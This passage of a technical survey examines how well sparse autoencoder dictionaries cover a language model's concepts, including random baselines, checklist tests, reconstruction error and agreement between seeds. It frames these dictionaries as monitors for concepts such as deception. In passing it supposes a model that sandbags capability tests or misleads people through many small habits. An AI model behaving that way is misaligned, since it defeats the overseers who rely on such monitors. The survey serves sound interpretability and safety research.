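*SAE-Audit* (Shen, November 2026) used a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Llama 3.1 8B to predict the outcomes of clinical trials. One language model named the 11,082 latents that were active on enough passages from trial protocols. A second model saw only a latent's name and had to pick out new passages on which that latent fired. Its picks had a correlation of at least 0.7 with the actual firing for 1,772 latents, which is 16% of the named latents but 2.7% of the dictionary. Neither figure measures the share of the whole dictionary that is interpretable, since many other latents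 may respond clearly to things that trial protocols never mention.

Several latents can also share one meaning. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 latents from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, that experts had labelled by hand for an earlier project. The experts had used only 235 different labels. About 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

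Not all of these are duplicates. The latents come from many dictionaries, trained at different points in the two models, and the 101 plural-noun latents are spread over 18 layers. A model may carry the same information from one layer to the next. In other cases, latents with the same short label respond in different contexts. According to the experts' notes, some plural-noun latents respond in algebra and others in several languages. Duplication is more likely for the ten latents labelled "she", which all come from the same component of the same layer.

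If every label is accurate and every latent has one meaning, the 722 latents stand for between 235 and 722 concepts. The interpretable share is 100% whether the number is 235 or 722. Splitting also makes a random sample favor concepts that have several latents. San Francisco has eleven in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, so it is eleven times as likely to be drawn as a concept with one.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

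An interpretability score is hard to judge without knowing what a meaningless dictionary would score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) therefore trained dictionaries on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. They drew 100 latents from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each latent and used it to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated that latent.

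In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. Scores fell to about chance only in a separate control, where the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token.

This control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still responds consistently to the same token, so a dictionary can learn a latent for that token, and "the word *file*" is a clear label for it. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, they found many latents for single tokens and could make little sense of the rest. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did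 not grow in this way.

The scores are accurate for these latents, which do have a clear meaning. But if a network that has learned nothing can produce a high share of interpretable latents, a high share is not evidence that a dictionary has found learned concepts such as deception.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the dictionary instead. In one version, each latent's decoder direction started at random, and training could turn it by at most about 37 degrees (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They drew 200 random alive latents from each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini labelled each latent from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the label to distinguish 50 passages that activated the latent from 50 random ones that did not. With the BatchTopK design, average accuracy was 0.88 for the restricted dictionary and 0.90 for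 the ordinary one.

The paper argues that such a dictionary is very unlikely to have found the model's own directions. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of 73,728 random starting directions lies within 37 degrees of a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$.

However, a latent can track a concept without matching its direction that closely. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance, and the restricted dictionary can still learn a lot. The restriction also doesn't apply to the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, and the interpretability score measures only when latents fire.

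Freezing the encoder at random values is therefore the more informative control. The result was much weaker, with about 30% of latents scoring above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. That is still a large share for latents whose firing patterns are essentially random. One possible reason is that a trained model already places similar texts close together, so even a random direction can pick out some groups of them.

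Both papers limit their conclusions. Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries fail to capture what trained models have learned, and they cite earlier work in which dictionaries extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

Some stricter tests distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. When Shen replaced the trained dictionary with a random one, the share of the predictor's units with a usable name roughly halved. This supports the view that training a dictionary adds something. But about half of the nameable share might have appeared without that training, so researchers should report the interpretable share alongside the share for a random control.

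### Errors in automated explanations

Scores can be high because the test is easy. Suppose 2% of texts concern cooking, and a latent labelled "cooking" fires on half of them and on nothing else. In a test like the one with GPT-4o-mini, all 50 activating passages concern cooking, and so do about 1% of the random passages on which the latent doesn't fire. A judge who relies on the label will be right about 99.5% of the time, even though the latent misses half of the texts about cooking and would therefore make a poor monitor.

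Using human judges instead of the language model would not fix this, because people would also give the cooking latent a nearly perfect score. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, reports that three people repeated the labelling and prediction for 30 latents and that GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the model applies labels much as people do.

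McCann proposes a harder test, in which the judge must use a latent's label to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that activate a similar one instead. The label "plural nouns" would do badly if both latents respond to plural nouns. But the test needs roughly 32 times as many judgements per latent.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied where automated explanations go wrong. Three specialists used the team's software to sort the 16,384 latents of a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B, each of which had explanations from three language models. The specialists classed 45–51% of the latents as well explained. Most of the others were "noisy", meaning that the passages that activated them had no coherent pattern. Better explanations would not help with these, because the problem is in the latents themselves.

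A rule that used only automated scores classified 58% of the noisy latents as well explained. The researchers tested the rule on 233 latents that one of them had labelled with the help of a language model. The labels reflect one person's reading of the categories, but an error rate this high could substantially inflate estimates of the interpretable share that rely on scores alone.

The figure of 45–51% also rests on latents that were not chosen at random. Each specialist gave a final category by hand to only 85 to 106 latents, which the software had selected for being typical or hard to classify. A classifier extended their judgements to the rest, and its labels matched the reference set poorly. If each specialist had judged the same number of randomly drawn latents, they could have estimated the share to within about 10 percentage points without a classifier.

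Examining a latent on its own cannot reveal absorption. One latent in this dictionary fires on words that begin with "sta", but apparently not on "state", which has its own latent. In a random sample, both would count as interpretable.

### Why a sample cannot measure coverage

A random sample of latents cannot show how many of the model's concepts have no latent in the dictionary, even if the sample is large and every latent in it is judged correctly. Suppose that all 100 latents drawn from a dictionary with 12 million alive latents are interpretable, and that no latent tracks more than one concept. The interpretable share is then probably above 97%. The sample would look the same whether the model represents 15 million concepts, of which the dictionary covers at most 80%, or 1.2 billion, of which it covers at most 1%. Bricken and colleagues treat interpretability and coverage as separate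 questions in their own study, and say that they are "least able to answer" how much of the layer their latents capture.

A random sample is also a poor way to find a particular latent. If only one of the dictionary's 12 million latents is for deception, 100 draws have a 1 in 120,000 chance of including it. A researcher would need 6 million draws for an even chance of finding it. Even if 12,000 latents concerned deception, 100 draws would miss all of them about 90% of the time. To find out whether the dictionary has a latent for deception, a researcher has to look for that concept directly. Estimating coverage requires sampling concepts instead of latents.

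## Looking up known concepts in the dictionary

A researcher can sample concepts instead of latents by listing concepts that the model certainly represents and looking for a latent for each one. The share of these concepts found in the dictionary is an estimate of its coverage for that kind of concept. Templeton and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet.

They gave the model a short prompt that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent activates on, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. For example, an explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but one that said "especially"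 Feynman would just pass.

When asked, the model could list all 32 London boroughs, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, which has 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They found none for the other 13 or so.

The true figure could be higher. The right latent may rank sixth or lower, as the Lakers latent did when it ranked 70th by activation, or its explanation may be too vague to pass. The dictionary also covers only the model's middle layer, and a model that can name a borough might represent it mainly in another layer. The true figure could also be lower, because the person judged only the explanations and didn't check when the latents fire. A latent with a wrong explanation could pass, and so could a latent for one part of a borough. The test also doesn't measure how often the latents it finds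 fail to fire when their borough comes up.

### How common a concept has to be

The researchers then looked at which concepts have a latent. They used four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) with 100 to 200 concepts in each. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names, ranging from common to rare, and counted how often each name occurs in text similar to the dictionary's training data. The counts contain some errors. For example, a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

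Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. In between, the chance of finding one rose along an S-shaped curve. For a dictionary with $n$ alive latents, the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{n},$$

measured in mentions per token. The threshold was similar in all four categories, and the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided once the researchers multiplied each frequency by $n$.

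| Dictionary | Alive latents | Frequency for an even chance | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens | 970 |
| 4 million | About 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens | 370 |
| 34 million | About 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens | 83 |

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule comes from Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common item is about $1/r$ as frequent as the most common one. If the most common concept has frequency $C$, the concept of rank $r$ has frequency $C/r$. A dictionary with $n$ alive latents, one for each of the $n$ most common concepts, would therefore have a threshold of $C/n$, and doubling $n$ would halve it. This explains why the threshold is proportional to $1/n$, but not why the constant is close to 1. Real dictionaries also don't fit the assumption of one latent per concept, because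 they give some common concepts several.

Zipf's law also suggests how a dictionary can seem nearly complete while lacking most concepts. Suppose a model represents a billion concepts and the dictionary has a latent for each of the 12 million most common. It then covers only 1.2% of the concepts, but about $\ln(12\text{ million})/\ln(1\text{ billion})$, or 79%, of all mentions. Someone who tried the dictionary on ordinary text would seldom find a gap.

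A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is about 83 times too rare to have an even chance of a latent in the 34-million-latent dictionary. An even chance would require a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of occurrences in the training text, that text must also grow 83-fold. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of about 83², or 6,900.

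Leaving fewer latents dead would help somewhat. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary trained on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead. That left about 15 million alive, more than in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that is twice as large.

The researchers trained the dictionaries on text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training text, so the same concepts are rare in both. Some rare concepts may therefore have no latent because the model hardly learned them, which is not a failure of the dictionary. The boroughs are better evidence of a gap because the researchers confirmed that the model had learned them.

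### Rare concepts that matter for safety

Broad concepts such as lying are common in text, and the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have latents for deception, secrecy and biological weapons. If the frequency rule carries over to these kinds of concepts, gaps are more likely among narrower ones, such as a particular pathogen or a model that fails a test of its abilities on purpose. The rule may not carry over exactly, because Templeton and colleagues measured it on things with one-word names. A person can lie without using any particular word, so nobody can count instances of lying by searching for a string.

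The kind of training text matters as well as the amount. The dictionaries' training data contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users, so a concept that arises only in such conversations could be common in daily use and never appear in the data. The dictionaries may therefore lack latents for some of these concepts, but this has not been shown, and latents can generalise beyond the kind of data they were trained on. One latent learned from other dialogue fires on a wide range of prompts in Claude's format, and many latents fire on images although the dictionaries were trained only on text. The researchers hope that a latent trained on abstract discussion of a danger will also respond to specific instances of it.

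A failed search for a latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a model does or does not represent some concept, and that the dictionary has latents for 60% of the represented concepts of that kind. If the search never produces a false match, then after it fails, the probability that the model represents the concept is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%.$$

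For a rarer kind of concept, with 10% coverage, the probability falls only from 50% to 47%.

A search for single latents will also miss a concept that several general latents specify together, as in Templeton and colleagues' New York City example. Searching for combinations is much harder because 12 million alive latents form about 72 trillion pairs, and many more pairs than single latents would match a short list of prompts by chance.

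### Scoring a list with probes

Labelled text can take the place of the person who reads explanations. In 2024, Gao and colleagues collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on matters such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task they fitted a one-variable classifier to every latent in turn and kept the best result:

$$\min_{i,w,b}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log\sigma(wz_i+b)-(1-y)\log(1-\sigma(wz_i+b))\big].$$

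Here $y$ is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if not, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $w$ and $b$ are the classifier's two adjustable numbers. A low value means some latent $i$ predicts the label well. But $z_i$ is the latent's score before the encoder sets any scores to zero, so a latent can predict the label well on texts where it would not have fired. This makes the test a poor guide to latents that don't fire.

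The best latents predicted the labels better than the best single entries of the raw activations did. Their predictions improved as the dictionary trained, although the training used no labels. Gao and colleagues warned that the method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural for a model to have.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar test in a standard set of benchmarks and applies it to more than 200 dictionaries. For each concept, the test trains a linear classifier on only the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept. With $k = 1$ the test checks for a dedicated latent, and with $k = 5$ it also counts concepts that a few latents encode together. In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a classifier that used $k$ entries of the raw activations reached an accuracy of 65%. All the dictionaries scored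 clearly higher, but their scores fell within a narrow range.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the test on a public dictionary of about 65,000 latents for that model. The average accuracy was 72% with one latent and 85% with five. These averages don't show what share of the concepts the dictionary covers. An average of 72% could mean that every concept has a mediocre latent, or that half of them have a latent with 94% accuracy and the other half have none better than chance. To estimate coverage, a researcher has to set a minimum accuracy and count the concepts that reach it.

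The lists for this test are also short, with five datasets in the original benchmark and 113 in a newer version. When Chanin reran both versions with different random seeds, a difference between two single-latent scores was reliable only if it reached 3.5 percentage points on the short list or 0.4 points on the long one. Even on the long list, variants of the same dictionary design were hard to tell apart.

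A classifier can also score highly when the dictionary has recovered the concepts poorly. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Each dictionary had 4,096 latents, enough for at most a quarter of the directions. For almost every dictionary, a classifier using 16 latents was over 99% accurate at detecting whether one of the 4,096 most common directions was present. Yet the average cosine similarity between a dictionary's directions and their closest true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier can make up for imperfect latents by combining them, so a nearly perfect score does not mean that each concept has its own latent.

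Larger dictionaries do not improve every score. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption got worse in most designs as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. This is the same trade-off as in the Tower Bridge example.

### What a random dictionary would score

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) show in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* why a coverage figure needs a baseline. They studied AlphaEarth, a model that summarises a year of satellite images as 64 numbers for every 10-metre square of land. They took their checklist from published maps, which contain 159 classes common enough to test, including types of forest, soil, road and building.

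The researchers counted a class as covered if at least one unit separated it from other land with an AUROC of 0.60 or more, where 0.5 is chance. Units that were reliably less active on the class also counted. The researchers applied the same rule to 1,024-latent dictionaries and to the raw numbers. The table includes two random controls. The frozen decoder keeps its random directions while its encoder is trained, and the untrained dictionary is entirely random.

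| Representation | Units | Classes covered at 0.60 | Classes covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 64 | 151 (95%) | 147 (92%) |
| Trained, Matryoshka design | 1,024 | 146 (92%) | 126 (79%) |
| Trained, BatchTopK design | 1,024 | 140 (88%) | 116 (73%) |
| Frozen random decoder | 1,024 | 129 (81%) | 110 (69%) |
| Untrained random dictionary | 1,024 | 120 (75%) | 88 (55%) |
| Trained, ReLU design | 1,024 | 111 (70%) | 87 (55%) |

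The BatchTopK dictionary covers 88% of the 140 classes and an untrained dictionary of the same size covers 75%, so training accounts for at most 20 classes, if the comparison is fair. The trained ReLU dictionary covers fewer classes than the untrained one. Each row comes from a single training run, so BatchTopK's 11-class lead over the frozen decoder could change with another seed.

Random dictionaries do well partly because the pass mark is low and each class has 1,024 chances to find a match. Consider a latent that fires on a share $p$ of a class and never on anything else. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is

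$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.5 + \frac{p}{2},$$

so it reaches 0.60 when $p$ is only 20%. The class then counts as covered even though the latent has a miss rate of 80%. The same formula can understate coverage when a dictionary splits a class. Ten latents that each fire on a different tenth of the forests would all score 0.55, and the class would count as missing although together they cover all of it.

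As a baseline, the raw embedding covers more classes than any of the SAEs, because the information was there before anyone trained a dictionary. But the median embedding coordinate is linked to 12 of 20 broad groups of classes, so it is a poor label for any of them. Of the 672 Matryoshka latents that separated any class better than chance, 88% were linked to at most one group. The figure was 89% with a frozen random decoder, so this specificity comes from sparsity, not from learned directions.

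Benson and colleagues also point out that the outcome can depend on the rule for matching units to classes. If each unit could count only for its best class, the raw embedding could cover at most 64 of the 159 classes, and the dictionaries would look far better.

Language models show a similar pattern. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with frozen random parts came within 3–8% of fully trained ones when a classifier could use five latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that use latents with ordinary ones under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The classifiers that used latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. A researcher who has enough labelled examples to test for a latent can usually train an ordinary probe on them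 too. If the probe detects the concept and no latent does, the concept can be read from the activations but the dictionary has no dedicated latent for it. This comparison gives firmer evidence of a missing latent than asking the model whether it knows the concept.

### Concepts that nobody listed

A checklist measures coverage for the kinds of concept on it. If these make up a share $w$ of everything the model represents, overall coverage is

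$$c = w\,c_{\text{listed}} + (1-w)\,c_{\text{unlisted}}.$$

If the listed kinds make up $w$ = 1% of the model's concepts and the dictionary covers 60% of them, overall coverage could be anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%. Testing more concepts of the same kinds makes the 60% estimate more precise but leaves coverage of the other 99% unknown.

Even within a category, the share of concepts that have latents depends on how the researcher chose the concepts. Templeton and colleagues chose cities that span a wide range of frequencies, and a different mix of common and rare cities would have given a different share. The threshold frequency is therefore a more useful result than the share. A random sample of 150 cities would estimate the dictionary's coverage of cities to within about 8 percentage points, and if all 150 had latents, the missing share would be below about 2% by the rule of three.

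The choice of concepts probably makes coverage look better than it is. People tend to list concepts that have names and that they have often met in text, and the frequency rule favours those concepts. Benchmarks are also limited to concepts with labelled examples, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can test only a small part of what language models encode. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly objects that earlier methods for image generators need people to define the concepts, and so miss patterns that the user has not noticed.

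An unmatched latent is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the AlphaEarth study, 80% of the Matryoshka latents that beat chance on at least one class were not linked to any of the 20 groups. Benson and colleagues note that such a latent may represent something the maps don't show, or may not represent anything a reader would name.

A list can also divide the world differently from the model, even in a board game, where the list seems complete because anyone can work out the position after every move. An Othello board has 64 squares, each black, white or empty, which makes 192 possible facts. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* describes an earlier search for latents that each detect one of these facts accurately. The search found such latents for only 33 facts, or 17%. The paper stresses that this result depends on what one assumes a latent should mean, and instead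 tests whether the latents together are enough to reconstruct the whole board.

Templeton and colleagues recall a related mistake from research on an Othello-playing model. The model represents occupied squares as belonging to the current player or the opponent, but researchers first assumed that it represented them as black or white. On occupied squares, a latent for "the current player has a piece here" would correctly indicate whether the piece is black only about half the time. Someone searching by colour would therefore find no latent for black, even if the dictionary had recovered the model's own concept perfectly.

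Researchers could correct the list of concepts for Othello because they knew the rules and could test another description of the board. For a language model, evidence about unlisted concepts has to come from other sources, such as the part of the activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, or differences between dictionaries trained on the same model.

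## Whether a dictionary could be complete

A dictionary with a latent for every concept in the model would make checklists unnecessary. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues proposed a similar goal of finding every feature a network uses and then checking them all. Unlike a checklist, a full list would include dangers nobody had foreseen.

Elhage and colleagues expected capable models to represent deception, so they hoped to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits (the connections between features through which a model carries out a task). Showing this requires a complete list of the model's features, because a deception feature that researchers missed could be part of one of those circuits.

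Without superposition, the list would be easy to make. If each neuron in a layer had one meaning, researchers could list the neurons. In other layers, they could find one direction, remove it from the activations and look for the next. Superposition prevents this because removing one direction also removes part of every direction that overlaps with it. Penalizing activity during training eliminates superposition in toy models but makes them perform worse. SAEs instead leave the model unchanged and try to find its directions after training.

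The proposal assumes that the model's concepts form a definite list, that each concept is a direction, and that researchers can recover the directions. There are reasons for optimism about each assumption. Networks consist largely of linear operations, which can easily read a concept that is a direction. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of an activation predicts the activation's squared length almost perfectly, as one would expect if activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular directions. SAEs already find many clear latents without guidance about what to look for.

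### Whether every concept is a direction

The latents found so far show that many concepts are directions. But a dictionary could list every concept in a model only if the strong feature hypothesis is true. This hypothesis holds that everything the model represents is a direction, and that each direction has a meaning a person can understand on its own. Engels and colleagues cite an argument that the evidence supports only a weaker version, in which some features are directions.

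Critics of the strong version argue that a system can act on something without having an internal part that represents it. A chess program may choose one move over another because it searched millions of continuations and that move scored highest. The program stores its choice, but no single variable holds the reasons. Bacteria behave much as if they were trying to have as many descendants as possible, but nothing inside them represents that goal. If a language model misled people through many small habits, such as agreeing too readily and leaving out bad news, a full list of its directions might have no entry for deception.

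This argument also changes how to read the London test. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 boroughs, so it has learned their names, but it may not have a direction for each one. If some boroughs have no direction, the dictionary is not incomplete for lacking latents for them, and a larger dictionary would not supply them.

Some directions may also make no sense in isolation. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and the counter's value has nothing to do with the subject of the data. If a model has a direction for such a counter, the latent for that direction would fire on texts with no obvious connection, and a reviewer would probably mark it as uninterpretable. It is also unclear what counts as one entry on the list, since "dog" could be one concept or several hundred, one for each breed.

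None of this shows that deception in particular lacks a direction. But listing a model's latents can clear it only if every relevant concept is a direction, whereas finding a worrying latent requires this of just one concept.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Real dictionaries fail to reconstruct part of the activation, which is the most direct sign that they are incomplete. For Claude 3 Sonnet, this part was up to 35% of the variance. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding the rest, in every layer, with the same methods would take much more computing power than training the model. They were also unsure whether "all the features" is the right way to frame the problem.

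The unexplained variance cannot be converted into a number of missing concepts. Suppose a concept is present on a share $p$ of tokens and supplies a share $s$ of the activation's squared length when it is present. Leaving it out adds about $ps$ to the unexplained share. A million missing concepts, each present on one token in a billion and supplying a tenth of the squared length, would together add

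$$10^6 \times 10^{-9} \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or 0.01%. A dictionary could therefore explain 99.99% of the variance and still lack a million rare concepts. The error can also be high when nothing is missing. If every latent fired exactly when it should but 20% too weakly, 4% of the variance would be unexplained, because $0.2^2 = 0.04$.

Engels and colleagues tried to find out what the error consists of. They ran about 247,000 tokens of text through Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and used public dictionaries to reconstruct the activations. They then looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the error from the activation:

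$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + r.$$

If a dictionary's only flaw is that it lacks some directions, the error is the part of the activation along those directions, which a matrix can extract. Missing concepts should therefore appear mainly in the linear error, $Bx$, rather than in the nonlinear error, $r$.

The linear part accounted for between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. It shrank as dictionaries grew, as one would expect if larger dictionaries pick up missing concepts. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes when about the same number of latents fired per token. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If these trends continue, making dictionaries larger will never bring the error to zero.

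The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer undiscovered concepts than the linear error. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of it unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54% unexplained. The latents from the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability. Both differences are small. The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions, and adding it back to the reconstruction improved them by about as much as its size would suggest.

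The nonlinear error could arise even if the model has no unusual concepts. Since $x$ is a linear function of itself, any nonlinearity in $x - \hat{x}$ must come from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Latents that fire on the wrong inputs could cause it, and so could concepts that a sum of a few fixed directions fits badly. Replacing the encoder with a search for a better combination of latents reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part, which is some evidence against the explanation that latents fire on the wrong inputs.

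### Retraining with a different seed

If a model's concepts form a definite list and SAEs recover it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents each on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

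Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder and once for the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

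Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary responds to fragments inside longer words.

Other researchers found more agreement. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries on the small model GPT-2. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared GPT-2 dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty. All the comparisons in the table use a threshold of 0.7.

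| Work | Model | Latents per dictionary | Compared | Average share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Decoder | 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | Several sizes | Decoder | 94% |

The stricter matching rule may explain part of the gap, but the dictionaries' size and design matter too. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree less and that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agree more. But in the comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, a penalty design explained less of the variance (83%) than a TopK design with about as many active latents (89%).

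Latents varied widely around the 75% average. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable latents fire less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels mention word fragments more than three times as often. Removing them worsens the reconstruction only slightly. Longer training helped, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

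Agreement between seeds at least distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automated interpretability scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights, few latents recurred across seeds.

The unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same subspace, even though their individual directions differ, so an unstable latent need not be a concept that the other dictionaries missed. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with 100 artificial directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but a latent in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because a plane can be divided into directions in many ways and each run produced a different division.

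### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues investigated whether larger dictionaries contain new concepts or only finer versions of old ones. They added latents one at a time from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents to a dictionary of 768. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there.

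The larger dictionary has 657 latents, 43% of its total, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary. Adding one of these to the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, and adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary has no similar latent, and its error is 22% higher on text where this latent fires than on other text. For the larger dictionary, the difference is 13%.

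Other latents in large dictionaries recombine what smaller ones contain. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes as six directions. A dictionary with six latents needs two to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The model still has only six directions, even though the larger dictionary looks more detailed.

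To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein was partly a mixture of science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something that its parts do not. The result still casts doubt on the idea of a definite list, because Einstein can be one entry in a large dictionary and a combination of entries in a small one. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

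### Estimating the total from an overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If 10% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 10% of the fish. This method is called capture-recapture. Applied to two dictionaries with $n_1$ and $n_2$ latents, of which $m$ are shared, it would estimate the total number of concepts as

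$$\hat{K} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

For example, the two Pythia dictionaries have 32,768 latents each and share 42% of them, or about 13,800. The formula gives a total of about 78,000 concepts. When two dictionaries are the same size, the estimated fraction of all concepts that each one covers equals the fraction of latents they share, which is 42% here.

The formula assumes that every concept is equally likely to get a latent and that the dictionaries are independent. Results from the other seven Pythia dictionaries contradict this. If every concept had a 42% chance of getting a latent in each run, about 1.3% ($0.58^8$) of one dictionary's latents would have no counterpart in the other eight, but the actual share was about 35%.

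Some latents must therefore recur in almost every run and others in hardly any. Suppose that every run learns the same 38% of its dictionary, and that the rest comes from a large pool in which each concept has a 7% chance of being learned in each run. This fits both the 42% and the 35%. The pool would then contain about 290,000 concepts, which raises the total to about 300,000 and lowers coverage to 11%. Adding another million concepts that no run learns would not change either observed figure.

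The estimate is too low if some concepts have a better chance of being found than others, which we should expect because common concepts are more likely to appear in any dictionary. For example, if the 94% agreement holds for GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 latents, the formula gives a total of 817 concepts. But the dictionary of 1,536 latents has 657 with no counterpart in the smaller one. If each of those is a separate concept, there are at least 1,425 concepts.

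The estimate can also be too high. Unlike fish, which stay the same between catches, latents can differ between runs because two runs can divide the same region of activation space differently. The formula then counts the unmatched latents as separate concepts. Since the two errors work in opposite directions and nobody knows their size, the overlap does not give a reliable upper or lower limit on the total.

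### When two runs have to agree

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) studied when retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) must give the same result. They call an SAE identifiable if two independent training runs, with unlimited data, produce nearly the same directions and nearly the same activations on every input. Differences in the order or sign of the latents do not count.

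In the Tower Bridge example, this can fail because the activation (3, 4) equals both 5 units of Tower Bridge and 3 units of London plus 4 of bridges. An SAE allowed up to two latents at a time, with no penalty on their activations, can use either description. Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well but fires different latents on some inputs. Two runs could learn identical directions and still differ in when a latent fires.

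They also give conditions that rule this out. The most important is that, for some small $\delta$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{dec}\,z\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

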